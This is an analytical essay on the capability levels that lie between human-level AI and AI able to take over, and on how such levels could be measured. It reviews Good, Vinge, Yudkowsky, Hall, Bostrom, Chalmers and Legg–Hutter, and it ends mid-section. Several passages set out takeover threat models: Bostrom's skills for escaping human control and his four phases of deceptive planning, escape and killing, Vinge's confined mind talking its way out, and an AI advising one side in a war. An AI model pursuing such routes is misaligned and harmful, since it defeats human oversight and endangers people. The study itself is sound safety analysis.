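# Levels of machine intelligence between human level and the ability to take over, and how to measure them

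## Human level, superintelligence and the range between them

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe its progress using two levels. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as able as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Arguments about AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes control from humanity, depend on a different level, takeover-capable AI. This is AI able enough that realistic human countermeasures might no longer prevent it from seizing control. A single system with the abilities of a typical person has no obvious way to overpower everyone else. A superintelligence probably would have one, but so might a much weaker system. An intermediate level is any level of general ability above human level and below takeover capability.

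AGI and ASI are very far apart. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI at the level of the median human and ASI above what large groups of experts can do. Their ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They note that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI. They draw no finer distinctions because their report does not need them, but an account of takeover does.

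Usage also varies between authors. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from the online essay Keep the Future Human, reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top-expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, a level no single person reaches. It places "human-competitive" and "expert-competitive" systems below that. Two people who forecast AGI for the same year may therefore expect very different systems, one matching an average adult and the other matching top experts in nearly every field. The median-human meaning is a better bottom for the range because expert level can then count as a step within it.

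### Why the range matters

How much warning people get depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI crosses it. If an AI needs only slightly more than human-level ability to take over, few systems will come between the first to match a typical person and the first whose flaws people couldn't recover from. If takeover requires far more ability and progress is gradual, people would see AI outperform them in one kind of work after another while they could still switch it off.

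Safeguards fail at different levels of AI capability. Expert review of an AI's work protects people only while the reviewers can tell good work from bad, and an isolated computer network contains an AI only until the AI can find a flaw in the isolation. To judge which of these safeguards still works, an engineer needs to know how far the AI exceeds human level and at which tasks, not only that it does.

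Systems in this range also matter for research because only they are both more capable than the people studying them and still under control. Researchers can learn little from weaker systems about how an AI behaves once it is more capable than its overseers, and they cannot safely test a system that could take over.

This range may not exist, though. Because AI improves unevenly, a system might gain the abilities needed for a takeover while it is still worse than a typical person at something irrelevant to taking over. It would then become dangerous without passing through an intermediate level of general ability.

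### Jagged profiles

AI systems have jagged profiles, with abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is a clear example. One of its tests, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists a score of 99.95% for the GPT-6 family on its *Results* scoreboard. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

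*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested 25 models, including Astra, on 522 questions about pictures and video clips. An attentive adult can answer these questions, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a person stops running after a bus. Twenty people scored 93.1%. Astra scored highest among the models, with 53.6% at its maximum reasoning effort.

Profiles of strengths and weaknesses also change quickly. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, eight weeks before GPT-6 nearly completed it. Between the same two generations, OpenAI's best result on the visual questions rose from 30.0% to 53.6%, a little over a third of the distance to the human score. By September, a July assessment of the models' weaknesses would have been badly wrong about ARC-AGI-3 but still roughly right about the visual questions.

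Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put numbers on this. For each task they take the model's score $x$, the human average $\mu$ and the human standard deviation $\sigma$ (the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread), and compute

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

which gives the model's distance above or below the average person in standard deviations. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's own $z$ values across tasks. A model equally far ahead of people at everything gets an index of zero, and so does one equally far behind.

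In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scores 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on an older set of visual puzzles. Its mean of 0.49 is nominally above human level but describes neither ability, and its index is 1.50. The example has only two tasks, and people who enter mathematics contests are hardly typical, so the figures only illustrate the method.

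The method is less useful above human level because Morris and colleagues clip each $z$ at a ceiling, for instance 3, to keep extreme results from dominating the index. A system slightly above the ceiling therefore gets the same value as one far better than every human. If human scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 reaches a $z$ of 3.

"The moment AI reaches human level" could thus mean the moment its average ability passes the human average or the moment its weakest ability does, and these may be years apart. Morris and colleagues determine a system's level of AGI by its weakest abilities, which they call the floor. By that standard AI reaches human level late, so the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

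It is unclear whether jaggedness makes a system safer. Morris and colleagues note that a complex harmful plan, such as a biological attack, requires several abilities, so a system with deep weaknesses may still need human help. They also expect that strengths in coding and AI research could speed up AI development while the system's weakest abilities are still poor. A weakness is reassuring only if a takeover requires the missing ability and the system cannot use a stronger ability instead. Chess programs, for example, beat the world's best players by using search instead of a grandmaster's intuition.

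People also differ greatly at any given task, and *Keep the Future Human* concludes from this that there is no single human level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one environment in which six of ten people cleared all seven levels and one person cleared none. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the contradictory news about AI and human ability to researchers comparing models with whichever people are easy to recruit, often graduate students or online workers, on whichever tasks a benchmark happens to contain.

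Whether a model counts as human level also depends on how reliable it must be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The paper selected questions that earlier models got wrong, so errors in ordinary use are probably rarer.

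Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define anything. Majumdar argues, in part, that humans are not general either, since they do well on the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for but fail at large-scale arithmetic. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer qualifies as an AGI. These points count against human level as an absolute property, but anyone can still check a more modest claim that names the tasks, the people, the resources allowed and the success rate required.

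### Order, differences and multiples

Another problem in measuring the range above human level is deciding what kind of number an ability score is. The psychologist Stanley Stevens published the standard classification of measurement scales in 1946, and it is easiest to understand using temperature.

An ordinal scale gives only order. A person who dips a hand into three basins of water can rank them from coldest to hottest but cannot tell how large the gaps are. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also gives meaningful differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. A ratio scale also gives meaningful multiples, because its zero is a real absence of the thing measured. Kelvin is a ratio scale that starts at absolute zero. Water at 20°C is about 293 kelvin and water at 10°C is about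 283, so the warmer water is 3.5% hotter, not twice as hot.

Each question about AI needs at least one of these scales. "Is system B more able than system A?" needs only order. "Is progress accelerating?" compares the size of one year's gain with the next, so it needs an interval scale. "Is B twice as able as A?" needs a ratio scale. The middle question causes the most trouble, because a chart of rising scores seems to answer it. Suppose a test gives the best system of three successive years 10, 20 and 30 points. If the points carry only order, then any rescaling that preserves the order is just as good, and the trend can come out in any of three ways:

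| Scoring | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 10 | 20 | 30 | steady |
| Points squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | accelerating |
| Logarithm of points | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.48 | slowing |

Much of AI evaluation is in this position. A common technique, item response theory, infers ability from which questions a person or model gets right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a dispute over how to interpret the resulting number. Some researchers treat it as an interval or ratio measurement, because it makes sense to say "this student has twice the odds of answering correctly". Others reply that any rescaling of the estimated abilities that preserves their order gives an equally valid model.

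Even ranking systems by capability takes some work. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as a mapping to numbers from systems related by "at least as capable as". Uneven abilities complicate that relation before any numbers are assigned. If system A beats system B at mathematics but loses to it at vision, neither is at least as capable as the other until somebody decides how much each task counts.

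*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a test of whether its AI ability scores have a true zero. If they do, scores for the same twelve models under different reference systems should be proportional to each other. Kelvin and Rankine temperatures are proportional in this way because both scales start at absolute zero and differ only in the size of the unit. Strong correlation alone would not show a true zero, since Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly but also differ by an offset. Romero and colleagues are fairly hopeful about building a scale for AI ability. Temperature also once had no agreed scale, and people built one from familiar reference points such as freezing and boiling water.

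Researchers who want a ratio scale today often measure what goes into AI instead. One such measure is effective compute, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms so that doubling their efficiency counts as doubling the computation. Its growth is usually given in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product, 11.25, down to one order of magnitude a year. They leave open whether ability grows in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor again, so it is unknown how far above human level a thousandfold increase would take AI.

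### The leading systems of late 2026

The best systems of late 2026 are better than top experts at some tasks and worse than ordinary adults at others. In November one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and computer checks confirmed the proof (Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On the leaderboards of Scale Labs, a benchmarking group, the top coding agents score about 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of long software-engineering tasks, but the best agent scores only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which covers many kinds of economically valuable remote work. The top score on the visual questions of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* has risen slightly to 55.4%. Observers disagree about what this mixture means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the proof does not mean AGI has arrived, since a gifted mathematician had to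 guide the work (Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, compares the situation to having a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, when a weapon needs 90% (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus is judging whether AI can do without people, while Yudkowsky worries that the process behind the proof may carry over to AI research. A system could become dangerous by that route while still weak at vision and remote work.

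## How early writers on AI takeover described the danger level

### A machine that designs better machines

The idea that AI could pull far ahead of people by doing AI research goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

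Good presented the machine mainly as something to hope for, and opened the paper by arguing that human survival depends on building one early. He mentioned the danger only as a condition, writing that people would never need to make another invention as long as the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition is stricter than the argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same process while being hopeless at law or poetry. The definition may also be too weak, because Good compares the machine with a single person. Thousands of people develop computers together, and a machine well ahead of the cleverest of them might still make slower progress than the whole group.

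In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) discussed the danger that Good had passed over. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also set the threshold lower, at any intelligence greater than human, whether it came from a computer, a network, a close link between people and computers, or biology. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. A mind that could do this even faster would speed up progress again, including progress in making more intelligent minds.

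Vinge distinguished two ways a machine could exceed people. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind running very fast, which Vinge thought was already enough to defeat confinement. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and in that time the prisoner would probably find helpful-sounding advice that led to release. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, which speed alone may never produce, just as a dog's mind running for a thousand years might not arrive at one human insight.

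Vinge said little about how anyone would recognise the threshold. Most forecasts at the time relied on comparing computers with the brain. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected they were as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge expected some early signs, such as the automation of increasingly skilled jobs, but thought that crossing the threshold would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

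### Self-redesign below human level

Good and Vinge both measured the machine against people. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that an AI's ability to redesign itself mattered more, and that an AI might acquire this ability before matching people overall. The paper describes a "seed AI", which is designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. Yudkowsky's notice *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* defines it more briefly as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code".

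Human culture also builds on itself, since knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work stay roughly the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, each gain also improves whatever is doing the improving. This would not make a weak AI take off. At first the AI would contribute so little that its programmers would account for almost all progress, and Yudkowsky divides the change from there into four stages:

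1. The AI does no more than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing their design.
2. The AI improves a handful of its own components, but its total contribution is small.
3. The AI does a significant share of the work, while the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all overall progress.
4. The AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time.

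Yudkowsky points out that the list is incomplete. The next stages would be an AI that contributes as much as its programmers, then one that contributes more. Yudkowsky also describes a point of open-ended self-improvement, beyond which progress can continue without programmers. By the time an AI at that point has used up every improvement it can see, it has become intelligent enough to see new ones. An AI just short of that point would run out of ideas and stop improving.

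An AI might reach the danger level early because people are poor programmers. Evolution did not prepare humans for programming, and Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. An AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human vision, could program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs. It could also put far more effort into each piece of code, as compilers already do.

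Yudkowsky rejected human equivalence as a milestone because an AI with hardware so different from the brain would be unlikely to have a human balance of abilities. The uneven abilities of current AI systems pose the same problem. Yudkowsky also saw no reason for progress to pause at human level. If the danger level is the point where open-ended self-improvement begins, it could be below human level, and there would then be no intermediate levels.

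The paper offers no way to find that point. Yudkowsky writes that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is ..." and that nobody knows how fast progress would be after it. The requirement might be quite low, since evolution eventually produced general intelligence without being intelligent itself. In the later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky devotes a section to the minimal conditions for an intelligence explosion but still describes the wider subject as an open problem.

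### Named levels above human

*Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI*, explicitly lists levels below and above the human range, which the earlier texts did not. Hall built the names of the levels from Greek prefixes.

| Level | Position | Hall's description |
|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | below people, and under their control | most AI when Hall wrote |
| Diahuman | crossing the human range | AI that comes to learn on its own and eventually decides what to learn |
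| Epihuman | just above any individual | the equal of about a thousand very bright people working on one project |
| Hyperhuman | far above people | a thousand epihuman AIs tightly integrated, as productive as the human race |

Two more terms apply at any level of ability. A parahuman AI is built to work closely with people, and an allohuman AI has senses or motives unlike theirs.

Hall treats "diahuman" mainly as a phase because different abilities cross the human range at different times. When he wrote, AI had already passed people at chess but had not caught up with them at reading and writing. By that description, the leading systems of late 2026 are still diahuman, since their abilities are still uneven.

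Hall is most specific about danger at the epihuman level. An epihuman AI could earn perhaps $100 million a year, but it "couldn't take over the world or even an established industry". It also wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. Hall estimated that about a thousand top people were working on the basic problems of AI, so an AI equal to a thousand such people could improve itself only about as fast as AI was already improving. It would also have to choose between improving itself and making money.

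This is a numerical reply to Good's argument, but the number depends on the size of the research field. In a field of a hundred thousand equally able researchers, the same AI would add only one percent to the effort. Hall expected a hyperhuman AI, equal to about a million bright people, to improve itself much faster than people could improve it and to do more or less what it liked, unless other AIs stood in its way. Hall's takeover level therefore lies between the equivalent of a thousand and a million bright people, and the list has no levels in between.

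The arithmetic behind the levels is rough. Hall expected a human-level program to run a thousand times faster after ten years of better hardware, which requires computing power per dollar to double every year. With the 18-month doubling that Yudkowsky used, it would run only about a hundred times faster. Hall also wrote that the thousandfold AI would read an average book in one second, which implies that a person needs only 17 minutes. The other examples, such as doing a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks, fit a thousandfold speedup much better.

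Hall's list also treats a thousand people as interchangeable with one person who has a thousand times as long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates these and describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one, including today's companies and scientific communities. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

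*Superintelligence 5*, a post from researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, shows why his three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) are hard to put on one scale. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little faster than one. For quality, it is not obvious what "ten times" would mean. Bostrom argued that the three forms are equivalent in the long run because each could build the others, but this does not help to compare two systems before that point.

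### The crossover point

Bostrom's account of how AI would pass through the range above human level rests on one equation, as the reading group's *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom illustrates the equation with a rising curve of the system's ability, which starts near a human baseline. This baseline is the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in rich countries. The curve then passes "crossover", the point beyond which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by outside work. It later reaches the combined ability of all human civilization, and finally "strong superintelligence".

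After crossover, a more intelligent system contributes more optimization power, which makes it more intelligent still. This is Good's argument with a more exact condition, which depends on the AI's share of all the work that goes into improving it rather than on whether it can design better than a person can.

*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how hard that condition is to meet. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. To make its employees almost 10% more productive, Google would have to improve nearly everything they do by 10%.

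The example also shows that crossover depends on how much of the work others do, so it is not really a level of ability. The same AI could be past crossover in a small laboratory where it does most of the research, and well short of it in a company where ten thousand engineers do most of the work. In a simple model from the same post, two projects start at a tenth of the size of the world and grow equally fast at first. The project that supplies all its own inputs is at crossover from the start, while the project that gets help from the world reaches crossover only when it has grown as large as the world.

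The level of ability an AI needs to reach crossover also rises over time. Bostrom fixed the human and civilization baselines at their 2014 values, but crossover depends on how much people contribute to improving the AI. As their tools get better, they can contribute more, and the AI then has to do more to account for most of the total. An AI could in principle reach "strong superintelligence" by the 2014 standard before it reached crossover.

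In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, Grace mainly complained that the book gives no quantitative sense of where crossover lies or how much optimization power would grow. Without one, Grace thought, the same argument could apply to almost any technology that attracts more investment as it improves. Another problem is that the equation uses a rate of change in intelligence, which is meaningful only if intelligence has at least an interval scale. One participant asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as intelligent, or only more intelligent by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly objects that the book switches between three conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along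 a single dimension.

### From crossover to takeover

An AI that drives its own improvement still has to become able to defeat people. Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most, which the reading group's *Superintelligence 8* summarises:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for gaining support and escaping human control
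- hacking, for stealing money, computers and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for paying for the rest

An AI need not start with all six, because one that is very good at AI research could give itself the others.

Bostrom calls an AI's skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. An AI with all six superpowers could presumably take over, but less might be enough, since spies and fraudsters succeed without being better at deception than everyone else put together. The book does not say how good an AI would have to be at hacking if it were poor at persuasion, or how far it could fall short of civilization's combined ability and still take over.

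Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases, and the same gap appears there:

1. Researchers build a seed AI and improve it, with growing help from the AI.
2. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, sets off an intelligence explosion and develops any superpowers it lacks.
3. The AI makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. The AI carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

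The second phase begins at crossover, but there is no comparable marker for when the AI becomes capable enough for the third or fourth phase to succeed. This hardly matters if the explosion takes days, because the AI passes every level in between before anyone can respond. If it takes years, people would most need to know the level at which those later phases could succeed.

The chapter defines one capability threshold, which Bostrom calls the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. An agent above it could eventually take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its own survival, internally coordinated and unopposed. *Superintelligence 8* states that human intelligence is probably already above this threshold. Because the threshold assumes there are no opponents, it doesn't measure the ability needed to defeat them.

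Bostrom calls being able to win a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It depends on how far an AI or its makers are ahead of everyone else, so the same system might have this advantage one year and lack it a few years later, when rivals have similar systems. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, noted that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. A decisive lead is therefore more likely after crossover, but we can't tell from this argument how long after.

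The same discussion included rough estimates of how large a productivity lead a team would need. One participant questioned whether a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The team could instead concentrate on a smaller target, such as the armed forces, or steal what others produce. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought other people were more likely to seize a highly productive firm's assets than the firm was to steal everyone else's.

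Participants in Grace's discussion also disagreed about the historical cases. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, which might mean a modest advantage is enough, but they also had local allies and brought diseases the inhabitants had no immunity to. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that an AI could find human allies too. It might take over by advising one side in a war between people, so it would not have to match humanity's strength by itself. The superpower standard is probably much too high for that route.

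The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether power follows from intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he accepts that a small final increase in brain size brought humans enormous power, but notes that the much larger increase before it had no such effect. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence facing people to a person facing a mouse, but Davis suggests it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. On that view, even a good measure of intelligence would not show when an AI could take over, because power could stay nearly constant over a wide range of ability and then rise sharply.

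### Thresholds without instruments

All these authors define the danger level by what the system can do next, whether that is designing its successor, improving without help or outproducing the scientific community. These definitions improve on general comparisons with human intelligence because they pick out the ability that makes the system dangerous and ignore weaknesses that make no difference, such as a seed AI's inability to recognise faces. David Chalmers later turned Good's argument into a sequence of levels named AI, AI+ and AI++ in *The Singularity*.

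These authors gave no procedure for telling how close a particular system is to its threshold. The direct test of whether an AI can improve itself without limit is to let it try, and nobody could safely run the equivalent test for takeover. One way to get indirect evidence would be for a laboratory to record how much of its research the AI does, which would at least show whether crossover was approaching. Evidence about takeover ability would be harder to trust, because in Bostrom's third phase the AI is already hiding its intentions from the people who would have to test it.

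## Formal definitions that do not need an agreed intelligence test

The early accounts of takeover named dangerous levels of ability but gave no way to measure them. Two later proposals are attempts to define levels above human precisely without an agreed intelligence test. The philosopher David Chalmers defines levels by comparison with people, then restates Good's argument without relying on the word "intelligence". The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define a single score that applies to any system, from a random number generator to a superintelligence.

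### Chalmers's three levels

In 2010 Chalmers defined three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Recognising AI or AI+ only requires ranking systems and people by intelligence. The definition of AI++ compares the sizes of two gaps, so it needs at least an interval scale. AI+ is a single undivided category covering everything between the most intelligent person and AI++, and a takeover-capable system could be anywhere within it.

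Chalmers connects the levels with three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI within centuries. The extension premise is that AI+ will follow AI within decades, and the amplification premise is that AI++ will follow AI+ within decades. All three hold only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters could include a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build such systems.

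Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can produce geniuses just by getting better at it. Engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, so an AI that came from one would soon have a better successor.

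The amplification premise restates Good's argument as a series of steps. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis", that a more intelligent designer can design a proportionately more intelligent system. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, AI₂ can do the same, and enough steps lead to AI++.

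How far intelligence rises above AI₀ depends on the size of the steps. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, AI₄₉ is over a hundred times as intelligent as AI₀. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the sequence levels off about 21% above AI₀. Every system is more intelligent than its maker in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart just by ranking the systems.

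### Replacing intelligence with other capacities

Chalmers accepts that some researchers doubt there is any single thing called intelligence, and offers a version of the argument that works without it:

1. Choose a capacity G that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability. Write G(x) for the amount that system x has.
2. Write G′(x) for the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create.
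3. Call G self-amplifying if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if multiplying G by some factor in the systems that follow always multiplies G′ by at least the same factor.
4. Suppose people create a system with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. That system can create one with δ times its own G, and after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.
5. Choose a second capacity H that people care about, such as scientific ability. If a high enough G guarantees any given level of H, then H will also grow far beyond human level.

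Intelligence played both roles in the original argument. In the new version, people can disagree about what intelligence is and still agree that better programmers write better programming systems. Chalmers's examples of capacities people care about include creating weapons and taking over the world, and he leaves open which of them would grow with G. The link can also be indirect. G only has to correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H, so an AI that was very bad at military strategy might still be able to build a good strategist.

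The fifth step leaves open how much G is enough. If H is the ability to take over, the argument would be equally sound whether H arrived in the second generation or the fortieth.

Telling AI from AI+, or AI+ from AI++, still requires measuring something when G replaces intelligence. Programming ability is easier to compare than intelligence, since two systems can attempt the same job, but the third step refers to multiplying G by a factor, which requires a ratio scale. Suppose G doubles each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Replacing every value with 2 − 1/G gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The systems are in the same order, but on the new scale no later generation will ever be twice as able as the first.

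Chalmers concedes this point about intelligence. If the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore considers only measures that match our intuitions well enough for "far above human level" to keep its ordinary meaning. That is reasonable when comparing people with mice, but intuition is much less help in judging how far apart two systems are when both are more intelligent than we are.

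### Chalmers's reply to critics

In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the argument. In one of them, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise would be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter. His answer defends the importance of the conclusion but doesn't help locate a system between two levels.

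The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions rule this out, because each system must beat its maker by at least δ. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether real systems could keep producing successors that much better. Chalmers thought the prospects for an intelligence explosion might depend largely on this question, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support.

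The reply also includes a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences. A "superteacher" would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers. Superteachers would therefore train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, but few people would expect the explosion. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI design may well be different, but evidence about AI design is needed to show that.

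Chalmers also describes a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, which is about 160 million times as fast. Chalmers places it at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, but is unsure whether it would reach the mouse standard. If it's unclear whether even that speedup would meet the standard, the standard can't distinguish between the much smaller advantages that would come first.

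The argument supports an order of levels, in which systems more able than people could create systems more able than themselves. It does not establish how far apart the levels are, or how many generations separate the first AI+ from a system that could take over.

### A score for any system

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. The agent can be anything that receives information and acts on it, including a person pressing buttons. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two coin tosses will produce and earns a reward for each correct guess. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time.

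The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, described by how it would act after every possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
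- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen general-purpose computer called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

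There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone asked in an intelligence test what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

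Legg and Hutter rank several simple agents by reasoning about the formula. An agent that acts at random scores low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher than both, and it improves if it remembers more of its history or plans a step ahead.

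AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible $\Upsilon$ when it and the score use the same reference machine. AIXI starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. It updates these probabilities with each observation, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Legg and Hutter do not say where humans fall on the scale. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as people. The scale has a definite top, but the position of human level, where the range covered by this report begins, is unknown.

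Takeover ability would be just as hard to detect with this measure. An environment that included human society, with its computer networks and armies, would probably need a very long description and so have almost no weight. Two agents could then have nearly equal scores even if only one could defeat people in that environment.

### How the reference machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes only a few characters in a language with a built-in sort command, but several lines in a language without one. The reference machine acts as the language here, so changing it changes the weights.

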